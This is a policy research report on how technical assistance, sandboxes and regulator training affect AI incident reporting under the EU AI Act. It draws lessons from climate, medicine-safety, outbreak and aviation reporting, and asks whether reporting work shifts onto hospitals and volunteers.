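*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) gives the final figures for Spain's first AI sandbox. The ministry received 44 applications, and applicants included 18 small and medium-sized firms and 6 start-ups. Participants received training and advice on the law, analysed and adapted their systems, and then went through a compliance check. Eleven systems completed the programme in June 2026, and their providers received diplomas.

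Several regulators took part in the programme, including the AI agency AESIA, the data-protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). A firm that finished it should know which authority to contact after an incident, and perhaps someone who works there, which could save a small company a day or two. But the ministry has published nothing that shows whether any of the 11 providers could reconstruct an incident from its logs.

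Dividing €4.3 million by 11 gives about €390,000 per completed system. This overstates the cost of helping each firm, because the project also produced guides that anyone can use. Still, giving 100 firms the same attention at that rate would cost about €39 million, so most providers will probably get only the guides.

There are two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, with checklists. The guide to serious incidents, published by AESIA (2025), goes through Article 73 paragraph by paragraph and recommends five measures:

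- include incident reporting in the quality management system
- know how to contact the market surveillance authority
- know how to contact the provider
- know which legal category the AI system belongs to
- understand which fundamental rights it could affect

These measures would help the triage firm decide whether and where to report, but would not help it find out why its tool failed. The Act's logging requirement is separate, and other guides in the set may cover it.

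The guide's summary of the deadlines also leaves out the two-day limit for widespread infringements, although the guide reprints the paragraph that contains it. A company whose hiring tool discriminated in three countries could read the summary and think it had 15 days to report. AESIA wrote the guide before the Digital Omnibus passed and promised to update it afterwards.

### Why sandboxes stop before the incident

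Germany ran a smaller trial in 2025, in which two medical-device companies spent about five months in a simulated sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), the final report by Germany's network regulator and its partners, explains that the organisers did no technical testing because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. The companies mainly got guidance on how the AI Act, medical-device law and data-protection law overlap.

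Each company also received an exit report. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) suggests that these reports will help with technical documentation and may speed up the assessment that a high-risk system needs before sale. Support ends with the exit report, but the incidents that a provider must report under Article 73 happen after sale, so a firm will normally have left the sandbox by the time it needs help with one.

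The German report also recommends choosing companies with a legal question that matters to others and that they couldn't settle by asking a lawyer. This is sensible when places are few, because the answer can help the whole market. But a small firm that only needs help setting up logging would not qualify. The report suggests telling such firms about alternatives, including the EU's digital innovation hubs and testing facilities.

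The organisers concluded that companies mostly want regulatory guidance from a sandbox. Governments therefore seem to be supplying roughly what firms request, so if the help is the wrong kind, funders' choices may not be the only reason. This evidence comes from only two companies, however, and a firm that has never had an incident may not know what help it will need.

The EU is also paying to make national sandboxes more alike. The funding call listed in EuroAccess' *AI regulatory sandboxes* had a budget of €2 million for technical support, advice and common tools. The resulting project, EUSAiR, ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026. The European Commission says AI providers and regulators tested real cases against the Act in these pilots. EUSAiR does not seem to have published the results yet.

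The most expensive programme for firms goes beyond guidance and helps them test their products. The European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions* (2023) announced four groups of testing facilities, in fields such as healthcare and food, where developers get technical support to test products in real-world conditions. The EU pays €110 million of the cost over five years. The facilities' budget is about fifty times that of Spain's sandbox, so most of the money for helping firms goes to testing.

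That testing could prevent some incidents. If a facility had tried the triage tool on patients with unusual symptoms of sepsis, the firm might have found the fault before any hospital bought the tool, and might have kept the results for an investigator to compare later with the tool's behaviour in use. But the firm would still have to pay for its own logs once the tool was on sale.

### Training the regulators

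The best-documented help for governments is a project in which UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, trained AI regulators. The EU paid for it through the Technical Support Instrument, a fund that helps member states carry out reforms. The European Commission (2023) announced the project before the AI Act became law. The main recipient was the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), but the plan included other countries' authorities from the start.

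The project ran from December 2023 to December 2025. UNESCO first studied how authorities in the EU and elsewhere supervised AI, then trained officials, and finally consulted experts and other interested groups on recommendations. The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* reports that more than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries attended training in person. The project also produced three case studies, a training toolkit and a board game, and helped set up a global network of AI supervisory authorities.

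The RDI now has material to train new staff without UNESCO. The RDI (2025) offers ten of the documents for download, so authorities in countries that received no training can use them too. One of the three case studies, about an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits, gives staff good practice in handling the kind of bad decisions that existing reporting channels tend to miss. The other two cover a public-sector chatbot and the labelling of AI-generated content, which are further from a serious incident.

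Of the participants who gave feedback on the training, 97% said it met their needs and all said the case studies improved their understanding. People who enjoyed the course may have been more likely to respond, and the feedback doesn't measure whether officials got better at their jobs, for example at noticing that a provider's report has no model version.

The Commission states that the project "achieved its planned results", but those results were the courses, the materials and the feedback. No published evaluation seems to cover what the officials did afterwards. The organisers could have measured what officials learned by giving them the same incomplete incident report before and after the training and counting how many asked for the missing logs. They could have repeated the test a year later to see who had forgotten the training and who had left the authority.

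### Help with investigations

An authority with trained staff may still need a laboratory. The EU plans joint testing facilities that would test products at the request of a market surveillance authority or the AI Office. According to EuroAccess, they would also develop new ways to analyse AI systems. They would work only for public authorities, which should make their findings easier to trust in a dispute with a provider.

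Of the planned help, this comes closest to what an authority would need in the triage case. The authority's staff could send the laboratory the tool and the saved patient details and ask whether the ranking error was rare or common. An answer that came after the seven-day deadline could still support a recall.

So far the EU has paid for a pilot, called NoLeFa according to a United Nations event agenda. The funding call, Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, asked for tested procedures and tools, training material for authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. The pilot should make it easier to build a laboratory, but an authority with an urgent case can't yet rely on one. NoLeFa does not appear to have published results.

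The AI Office has more help. It already has outside contractors for model evaluations and can call on the 60-person Scientific Panel. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the office's new supervisory tasks and an EU-level sandbox would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. That leaves 38 new posts, almost as many people as the office's safety unit had in September 2026. The Omnibus has since given the office the extra supervisory tasks, but it is less clear that the office has received the staff, because the proposal's figure was an estimate and not a budget.

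A firm that wants help before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027 can't count on two other promises. The Commission's proposal had the EU-level sandbox starting in 2028, and Spain's government has approved a bill that would allow more national sandboxes.

### Help for governments outside the EU

Help for other governments is spread more thinly and often goes to researchers and civil-society groups. Much of it aims to give them more say in how AI is governed. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), fifteen organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026. The network works mainly in Africa, India and Latin America, and plans to collect evidence of AI harms and share it between regions. Its members aren't regulators, so they can't order a company to hand over logs, but they may hear about incidents that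 never reach an official.

The Center, a research organisation that works mostly on Africa, also trains people. It planned a free online course for 200 people but accepted more than 1,000 because of high demand. Its longer courses, run with three South African universities, cover ethics, human rights and economics. It also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from seven African and Asian countries, including Kenya, Ghana and India. The courses and the network could help a government write a better reporting law, but judging by their descriptions, none of the courses teaches officials how to investigate an incident.

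Some of the money raises a question about independence. The Center lists Google as its partner in a project to train African data-protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate the company. The partnership doesn't mean that Google shaped the lessons.

The Center's work with the University of Cape Town on the African Hub comes closer to incident reporting. In "learning circles" with community organisations, researchers are building registers of AI-related harm to women and girls. These registers could include harms that the public incident databases miss. They would be more useful if they also named the AI system involved, but victims often won't know which it was.

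Some people won't know that AI was involved. The Center's national survey, based on 3,095 interviews, found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what the term "AI" means. Such a person can complain that a bank refused a loan, but probably won't report that an algorithm made the decision. Training regulators does little about this unless they also learn to look for AI in ordinary complaints.

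### Who pays for logs and investigators?

Few of these programmes supply the resources that determined how much anyone could learn in the triage case. None appears to pay for a firm to store its logs, keep an engineer on call or rerun a supplier's model after an incident. None pays a national authority's permanent investigators either.

A partial exception is an EU call for compliance tools, reproduced on Ideal-ist, a site that lists EU funding calls. It asked for a prototype tool that small firms could use to assess their own monitoring after sale, along with personal technical and legal support. A good version might warn a firm before an incident that it deletes its logs too soon, though the firm would still need to pay for the extra storage.

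There is a reasonable case for leaving such costs to providers. A company that sells a triage tool can include the cost of logging in the price. A government that paid for one firm's logs but not its competitor's would also give the first firm an advantage, and the German report already raises the concern that sandboxes could distort competition in this way. Guidance avoids most of this problem because every firm can read it.

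That argument doesn't apply to investigators, who do a public job and have nothing to sell. It is also weaker for public hospitals, which can't easily raise their prices to pay for weekend staff to answer an authority. For funders who want to pay for something other than more guides, investigators shared by national authorities would probably be a good place to start.

We don't yet know whether any of this help leads to more complete reports or faster action, because no provider has had to file an Article 73 report. Spain could start to find out in 2028 by comparing the first reports from firms that completed its sandbox with those from firms it turned away, including how many contained the model version and saved inputs. The comparison would somewhat overstate the sandbox's benefit, since Spain chose applicants partly for the maturity of their systems and the quality of their paperwork.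 Practice exercises before then would make it fairer by giving both groups a baseline score.

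## Has technical assistance closed reporting gaps in other fields?

Countries have reported greenhouse gas emissions, side effects of medicines and disease outbreaks for decades, and richer governments and international bodies have spent years helping poorer countries report them. These fields therefore have a much longer record than AI for judging whether help produces better reports. As with AI, some of those who have to report have far fewer staff and much less data than others.

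### What a fair comparison needs

When reporting rises after someone pays for training, the training may not be the cause. Suppose a country's clinics send in 100 reports of side effects the year before a course and 300 the year after. The course may have worked, or the clinics may have started giving a new medicine to three times as many patients. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by counting the patients and comparing the country with a similar one that got no training, or got it a few years later.

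The evaluator would also have to read the reports, because 300 reports that leave out when the patient took the medicine may be less useful than 100 that include it. Someone should then check whether officials used the reports, and return a few years after the funding ends. Ideally, that person wouldn't work for the funder, because funders tend to count what they paid for.

None of the programmes below has published evidence that passes all these tests. Most of the evidence consists of correlations between countries that differ in many other ways.

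### Who filed the first climate reports

Climate reporting has the clearest figures because every country had the same deadline. Under the Paris Agreement, countries file a biennial transparency report every two years, and the first was due by 31 December 2024. The main parts are an inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, an account of progress towards the country's climate target and, for developed countries, an account of the support they gave to others (Moosmann, 2025, *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*). The least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to file.

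The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects, runs the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency (CBIT). GEF says the initiative aims to strengthen the national institutions that handle climate data, supply them with tools and training, and improve their reporting over time. The fund had expected to spend $55 million on CBIT in the funding period that ended in June 2022 but committed $86.3 million to 44 projects, according to its *Progress Report on the Capacity Building Initiative for Transparency* (2024). By October 2025, GEF (2025) put the total at $188 million for 104 projects in 98 countries, or about $1.8 million per project. It had also provided $116 million, roughly $1 million per country, to help 115 countries write their reports.

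The table combines Moosmann's figures for the deadline with later ones from the *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) by UNFCCC, the UN's climate body.

| Group | Filed by 31 December 2024 | Filed by 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly industrialised countries, with long experience of detailed reporting | 33 of 43 (77%) | No separate figure |
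| Other countries that had to file | 40 of 77 (52%) | No separate figure |
| All countries that had to file | 73 of 120 (61%) | 105 of 119 (88%) |
| Least developed countries and small island states, which could choose | 13 of 75 (17%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |

Most of the late countries eventually filed. The figure of 105 is also the stricter one, because it excludes countries that had sent reports missing any mandatory part.

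Ten of the 43 experienced countries missed the deadline too, so a lack of assistance can't be the whole explanation. Moosmann mentions slow approval procedures and trouble with the UN's electronic reporting tools, which were still changing in December 2024. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) summarises the many other reasons that countries with missing reports gave the committee. Money and training can help with some of these, such as gaps in emissions data or the lack of a working inventory system, but can do much less about armed conflict or a change of government.

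The committee calls its approach "non-punitive". By July 2026, 12 countries that had not filed a climate plan, a transparency report or both had never answered its letters. Committee members still disagreed about whether to publish the countries' names.

The reports that did arrive were better than one might expect. In *Are countries delivering on transparency?*, two researchers at CIFOR-ICRAF, an institute that studies forests and farming, scored the early ones. They found that the emissions data were generally accurate, but that countries gave limited information about governance, such as which institutions took part. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* covers 66 developing countries, of which 47 used at least one of the twelve simplifications the rules allow. Forty described the help they still needed, and 25 set out how they would improve later reports.

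It is hard to say how much of this is due to the money. The CIFOR-ICRAF researchers found that richer countries were much more likely to file early. Countries also ask for CBIT projects, and a government organised enough to ask is probably more likely to file even without one. Earlier reports are not a clean baseline, because developing countries wrote them under looser rules. An evaluator could still compare countries whose projects began early with similar countries whose projects began late, and this would be well worth doing before funders spend the next $188 million.

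GEF's own totals are not enough to show whether its support has closed the reporting gap. GEF lists 163 biennial transparency reports among its "supported outputs", but only about 133 countries worldwide had filed one by July 2026. The GEF figure presumably includes second reports that countries are still writing.

The GEF Independent Evaluation Office, a more independent source, assessed the grants that pay for reports and plans under five environmental treaties. It concluded that the grants were effective in meeting reporting requirements but less successful in influencing long-term policy. It is unknown whether climate reporting would continue without grants, because the grants have continued alongside it.

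The people who check the reports are also short of money. Expert teams had reviewed 84 countries' reports by July 2026, less than six months before the second round was due. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) mentions financial constraints and praises a first attempt, in Kigali, to review several of the least developed countries together. The compliance committee had not yet agreed how serious and persistent an error must be before it raises the matter with a country. Assistance has therefore helped countries produce reports faster than the system can check them.

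### Side effects of medicines

Medicine safety reporting is probably closer to AI incident reporting than climate reporting is, because it depends on someone on a ward suspecting that an ordinary-looking harm has an unusual cause. A nurse or doctor reports the suspected reaction to a national centre, which assesses it and passes it to VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages the database, supply national centres with training and shared software. Other donors have paid for similar work as part of programmes against diseases such as HIV. Because the help comes from several sources, there is no single budget to compare with the results.

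Results vary widely between countries. *A Systematic Review of Pharmacovigilance Systems in Developing Countries* (pharmacovigilance means monitoring the safety of medicines) found that the number of reports a year ranged from none in five countries to 50,000 in Thailand. The number rose over time in 12 countries and fell in eight. Countries met an average of about two out of nine measures of how well a centre did its core work. Malaysia met seven, and seven countries met none.

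Bahrain and Qatar are rich but were among the five countries with no reports, so money alone is apparently not enough. The eight countries with falling numbers included Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of the four that received the most reports. A regulator that treated falling numbers as a sign of failure would have worried about some of the strongest centres. Without a comparison group, the counts also can't show whether assistance caused any of the increases.

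The contents of the reports are a bigger problem than their number. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) examined the 8,438 reports that the country's regulator received and passed to VigiBase in 2017. That is about 150 per million people, not far below WHO's benchmark of 200. But the reports' average completeness score was only 0.456 out of 1, and only 11.3% scored above 0.8, the threshold for a well-documented report.

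The score, called vigiGrade, starts at 1 and shrinks with each missing item. A report loses half its score if nobody can work out how long after taking the medicine the patient fell ill. It loses 30% for each of several other items, such as the patient's age or the outcome of the illness, and 10% for less important ones. A report that lacks both the age and the outcome scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, slightly better than the South African average. The standard is demanding, since one missing 30% item keeps a report below 0.8. But the items are basic, and an expert can hardly judge whether the medicine caused the illness without them.

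Incomplete reports are less useful for later analysis. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* excluded many VigiBase reports because they lacked dates or the reason for treatment. It also cites research putting Africa's share of the database below 1%, even lower than its share of the public AI incident databases. *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, a study of HIV treatment in Uganda, quotes a 2023 review which found that in Africa "few regulatory decisions on medicines safety are drawn from local data". African regulators presumably rely on warnings from elsewhere, which work for reactions that are the same everywhere but not for those that depend on local diets, diseases or combinations of medicines.

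Malaysia shows that a country can do much better. According to *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports*, its centre receives more than 30,000 reports a year, and the country has been well above WHO's benchmark since 2009. Trained pharmacists process and assess every report, and an expert committee reviews it before it goes to VigiBase. But Malaysia began this work in the 1980s and joined the WHO programme in 1990, so it took about two decades to reach that level. The centre is also part of a government agency, which probably explains why it has lasted better than training does. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a donor-dependent centre when the donors leave.

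### Outbreaks and the scores that were supposed to predict them

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments adopted the International Health Regulations of 2005. These require countries to tell WHO promptly about outbreaks that might cross borders, and to build the surveillance, laboratories and staff they need to detect them. Governments must also score their own capacities every year, currently on 35 indicators.

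Participation was poor at first. In 2016 WHO introduced Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts visit a country that has agreed to take part and score its capacities from 1 to 5. The country can then use the weak scores to plan improvements and ask for funding. The United States alone committed about $1 billion to this kind of work from 2015.

*An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* and health coverage compared governments' scores for themselves with those given by outside experts, and found that the experts' scores were lower overall. The two sets agreed fairly well on which countries were stronger, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.79. So a government's own scores are a reasonable guide to its rank but probably make it look better prepared than it is.

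Before COVID-19, higher capacity scores were associated with better results. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease events. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that, among 96 countries, those with higher external evaluation scores had fewer deaths from infectious diseases other than COVID-19. Detecting outbreaks, the capacity that matters most for reporting, had the highest average score, at 3.23 out of 5.

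The same study found that external scores were of limited use in predicting how countries fared against COVID-19. The evidence on self-assessed scores is mixed. *Learning from COVID-19*, a review of nine studies, found that higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, though some high-scoring countries had severe outbreaks. Satria and Tsai (2025), however, ask in their title why self-assessed scores fail to predict how well countries controlled COVID-19.

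The scores may have measured plans and laboratories that did not work under pressure, or they may have measured something real that mattered less in a pandemic than a population's age or a government's willingness to act early. COVID-19 deaths are also an awkward test, because a country with good surveillance finds more of its cases and can look worse than a country that barely tests.

None of this research directly tests the effect of assistance. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) adjusts for national wealth, health spending and access to care because rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better hospitals. Even a perfect adjustment would show only whether capacity matters, not whether donors created it. *Learning from COVID-19* reports that middle-income countries improved their scores most, a slightly discouraging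 result for the hope that aid would help the poorest countries catch up. Because the scores come out every year, researchers could check whether they fall after a donor leaves. External scores would be a better measure, and the number of days between the start of an outbreak and the report to WHO would be better still.

### Audits with help attached

In aviation, assistance is tied more closely to what auditors find. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well governments supervise air safety. Auditors check, for example, whether a country has the right laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether it follows up on known problems. The country must submit a plan to correct each weakness, and ICAO or other countries may help carry it out. If auditors find an immediate danger, they issue a "significant safety concern", and other governments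 may restrict the country's airlines.

ICAO raised a safety concern about Thailand in 2015 because the country's aviation department had certified airlines without checking them properly. The government created a new aviation authority, hired specialists from an arm of the British regulator, and began recertifying the airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top safety rating until 2025.

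This is a good example of help aimed at a known fault and followed by an independent second check. But it is one country with no comparison group, and Thailand had a very strong reason to improve because its economy depends on foreign visitors who arrive by air. The British specialists might have achieved much less in a country with one small airline. The audits also cover all safety supervision, and incident reporting is only part of that.

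### Institutions that look capable

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that so much assistance disappoints because a weak organisation can win money and approval by copying the visible features of a strong one, such as its laws, job titles and procedures, without doing what the strong one does. They call this "isomorphic mimicry" and compare it to a harmless snake that has evolved to look like a venomous one.

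They argue that donors unintentionally make the problem worse. By the end of a three-year project, a donor can easily check that a country has passed a law or trained 200 officials, but it is much harder to check that the officials now make better decisions. Managers therefore learn that adopting a foreign model is safer than experimenting with something that suits local conditions. If the donor then gives the new organisation as many tasks as a mature one, the organisation may collapse under the work, a problem they call "premature load bearing". They recommend starting with a problem that local people want to solve, trying small changes, and keeping what works.

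Thailand's certificates fit the argument very well, because they looked the same as other countries' certificates but nobody had done the checks that give a certificate its value. The medicine centres in countries that seldom use their own data fit it fairly well, as does the finding that environmental grants produced reports more reliably than they influenced policy.

Other evidence suggests that the improvements go beyond appearances. The emissions data in the early climate reports were generally accurate, and many of the countries that wrote them had help. Malaysia's centre has most of the standard features of a good one, and it works. Countries with higher outbreak scores had fewer deaths from ordinary infectious diseases, which would be hard to explain if the scores measured only appearances.

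A lack of resources may also explain some of what looks like mimicry. A nurse with 60 patients might leave half a form blank because she has no time to finish it. She needs more time or a shorter form, whereas an agency that only wants to look busy might need a tougher inspector. A funder could also apply the mimicry argument after the fact, calling every failure mimicry and every success real capability. To avoid this, the funder would have to say in advance what a working institution would do, such as asking for missing dates within a week, and then check whether it did.

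Copying the form of a working reporting system may even be a useful first step. A country that files a thin climate report has to find out who holds its energy data, which should make the next report easier. The 25 countries that published plans to improve later reports at least know what is missing. I think funders can pay for the form if they must, but they should make the second payment depend on whether the system works.

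### What carries over to AI

The climate figures suggest that the EU should expect a slow start in December 2027. Nearly four in ten of the countries required to file missed a deadline they had known about for years, though most of those that missed it caught up within 18 months. Late changes to the reporting tools made the delays worse, which is a good reason for the European Commission to finish its incident template well before the first reports are due.

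Funders should also pay for people to read the reports, because in both climate and medicine, collecting reports was easier than checking or using them. The outbreak scores suggest that EU countries will be too generous when they assess whether their own AI authorities have enough staff, and that visiting experts from another country would be stricter.

Aviation's experience suggests a way to spend assistance money on firms. An authority could run a mock incident at a small provider, find, for example, that it deletes its logs after 30 days, help it fix that, and then repeat the exercise. This would cost more per firm than publishing a guide, but the second exercise would show whether the help had worked.

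Two smaller ideas would be easy to copy. Developing countries that use certain simplifications in their climate reports must explain what they can't yet do and estimate when they will be able to. A small AI firm could do the same for the parts of a report it can't complete. AI authorities could also adapt the vigiGrade score, with a large deduction for a missing model version or missing inputs and a small one for a missing serial number. Anyone comparing the firms in Spain's sandbox with those Spain turned away could use the same score.

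Other lessons carry over less well, because AI differs from the older fields in ways that matter:

| Field | Who holds the main evidence | How quickly the thing changes | Measure that most people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Governments, with data from industry | Slowly | Tonnes of greenhouse gas |
| Medicines | Clinics and patients | A medicine usually stays the same for years | Reports per million people; completeness |
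| Outbreaks | Clinics and laboratories | New diseases, but mostly familiar methods | Cases, deaths and days to detection |
| Aviation | Airlines and regulators, with flight recorders that the law requires | Slowly | Accidents per flight |
| AI | Mostly private developers and providers | Often within months | None yet |

The most serious difference between AI and other fields is who holds the evidence. A nurse whom a donor has trained to report side effects can look at the patient and read the name of the medicine on the box. When hospital staff are trained to report AI incidents, the AI provider still holds much of the evidence. Officials in Kenya or Latvia face the same problem. Training makes people better at asking for logs, but only a law or a contract can make a company keep them and hand them over. Aviation solved a similar problem by requiring flight recorders.

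Slow successes like Malaysia's are less reassuring for AI because the technology changes quickly. Malaysia could spend 20 years building its centre because a pharmacist who learned to assess a rash in 1995 could still use that skill in 2009. An official who learned in 2023 to investigate chatbots that give wrong answers would have been poorly prepared for the July breach, in which hundreds of agents worked together. Assistance for AI authorities probably has to be continuous and focus more on lasting skills, such as preserving evidence and testing rival explanations, than on particular systems.

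It is hard to tell whether technical assistance improves AI reporting, because there is no independent measure to check the reports against. Climate experts can check a country's reported emissions against its fuel use, and epidemiologists can count deaths. Nobody has an equivalent for the harm done by hiring tools, or the usage counts needed to interpret a rise in reports. The first evaluations will probably have to rely on how complete and timely the reports are, which is easier to measure than harm.

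## When does help move the work onto weaker parties, and what prevents it?

Helping one party report can create work for another. Suppose a government simplifies the form for providers by telling them to attach an account from the hospital. Providers save time because hospitals do more of the work, but the authority may get better reports, since hospitals know things providers don't. Because the same help can both produce more usable records and shift work, an evaluator has to measure the two effects separately.

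### Forty incidents before and after

Suppose 40 hospitals each have one serious incident with an AI tool in a year. Providers do all the reporting, and the authority can use only 10 of the reports. The government then pays for guidance and a new template, which asks hospitals to collect records, interview staff and write the first account. The next year brings another 40 incidents:

| | Before help | After help |
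|---|---|---|
| Providers' hours | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Deployers' hours | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total hours | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Usable reports | 10 | 20 |
| Hours per usable report | 240 | 160 |
| Deployers' share of the hours | 0% | 62.5% |

The number of usable reports has doubled, and each one takes a third less time. But hospitals now do most of the work, having taken on about 1.7 hours for every hour that providers saved.

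Hours per usable report would be 160 whether hospitals did most of the work or none of it, so that measure can't show whether work has shifted onto them. It also doesn't show that 20 incidents still produced no usable record, even though hospitals worked on those too.

The deployers' share of the hours shows neither how large the burden was nor what work the hospitals did. If hospitals had spent only ten hours in total and providers six, the share would still be 62.5%, but the burden would be trivial. The kind of work matters too. Interviewing a nurse is mostly new work, and the hospital can do it better than any provider, but the provider could find out in minutes which version of the model was running. If hospitals spent 1,600 of their 2,000 hours on interviews and patient records, the government has mostly gained evidence that was missing before, whereas if they spent 1,600 hours guessing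 about software, it has mostly moved a job to people who can't do it.

Neither measure accounts for how hard it is for each party to spare the time. The hospitals spent an average of 50 hours each, a little more than one person's working week. That would be a small burden for a university hospital but a noticeable one for a clinic with one administrator. Both measures also omit the authority's time. An evaluator could account for all this by recording hours by party and task, and comparing them with each party's staff numbers.

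### How the work moves

Contracts are one way suppliers could move work onto customers, by requiring them to keep their own logs, investigate first and pay for any help. The AI Act's exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses and the draft 24-hour rule for deployers show that this could happen, but finding out how often it does would take a survey of actual contracts.

Work can also move without a contract, because people tend to complain to the organisation they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a European Commission poll on faulty products. Consumers reported problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. With a hiring tool, that organisation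 is usually the employer, which would have to sort through the complaints and decide which ones to pass on, even if the law put the main reporting duty on the tool's provider.

A template moves work onto the reporter when it demands evidence the reporter lacks. If a hospital can't submit a form without entering the model version, its staff have to get it from the provider or guess. This claim also rests mainly on reasoning, with some indirect evidence. Wei and Heim cite health research in which the effort of filing discouraged people from reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence of low compliance even when reporting reactions to vaccines is mandatory. A demanding form may therefore reduce the number of reports the authority receives as well as adding to the hospital's work.

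Donors can take up officials' time in a similar way. Consider a hypothetical authority with three AI specialists and four donors, each of which wants a quarterly progress report. If each report takes three days, the authority spends 48 working days a year on them, more than a fifth of one specialist's time, which leaves less time for reading incident reports. A donor could avoid the problem by paying for an extra administrator.

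There is better evidence that incident reporting relies on volunteers and campaigners. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* says AI incident databases rely mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers who enter the data, and irregular donations. Wei and Heim write that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. For example, a volunteer can record that a hiring tool rejected the wrong people, but usually can't see the tool's logs.

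Campaign groups have the same difficulty. In a survey described in CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, 45% of civil-society respondents said that secrecy about when and how organisations use AI made oversight harder, and 38% said the same of secrecy about how developers' systems work. A group in Uganda reported lacking money and expertise, and groups in Argentina sent the government freedom-of-information requests about AI surveillance and got no answer. The survey shows that many potential watchdogs lack the resources for a job that governments might like to leave to them, but it covers oversight of AI in general and doesn't measure how many hours anyone spends on incident reports.

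If nobody was recording incidents before, though, a volunteer database adds knowledge without relieving anyone of a duty. It starts to shift the burden onto volunteers when a government treats it as a reason not to build its own reporting channel.

### More reporters without more duties

CSET proposes a hybrid system for the United States. AI firms and other relevant organisations would have to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would accept other incidents, and the public would have an easy way to report. All reports would use the same classification, and an independent agency would investigate the significant cases. CSET argues that each kind of reporting is inadequate by itself. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

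Extra reporters can make incident records more complete, as they do in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that reports covered 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system collected most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Similarly, a nurse could add to a provider's report by describing what she did with an AI tool's advice.

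Manufacturers can still file most of the reports when a system is open to everyone. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report file 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, although doctors and patients can report too. This figure doesn't measure who spent the most time on reporting or whose reports were most useful.

Whether a hybrid system shifts work onto weaker parties depends on who must report and who can choose whether to report. CSET's phrase "relevant AI actors" doesn't specify this. Bommasani and colleagues give a clearer example, in which developers must report and downstream users can choose whether to. For the triage tool, the provider would also have to report, because it knows the product and the developer may never hear about the patient.

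But Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that developers could earn an exemption from the mandatory requirements by doing enough testing before release and publishing a summary. This would usefully reward testing, but it could undo the division of work. If an exempt developer's model failed in a hospital, the hospital's voluntary report might be the only one. Lighter routine reporting would be a safer reward than an exemption from reporting serious incidents.

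### Who would pay for the remedies

Most remedies cost money, and whoever pays first may pass the cost on. No study settles who would ultimately bear these costs for AI reporting, so the last column is a judgement about who probably would.

| Remedy | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| One filing for several laws | The agency that runs the portal | Taxpayers, and national authorities that must connect their own systems |
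| Suppliers' duty to hand over logs | Model developers and other suppliers | Their customers, through higher prices |
| Fields that vary with the reporter's access | The authority | Taxpayers |
| Shared investigators | The governments that share them | Countries whose cases wait longest |
| Reliance on another authority's findings | The authority that investigates | Mostly the same authority |
| Protection for early reports | The authority, which may lose evidence for a fine | Victims, if courts can't see the reports either |
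| Funding for running costs | A government, a donor or a levy on providers | Whoever takes over when the funding ends |

### One report for several laws

If criminals tampered with the triage tool and stole patient data, the hospital might have to report under data-protection and cybersecurity law, and the provider might have to report under the AI Act. Such duties can multiply, and Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 US federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating one another.

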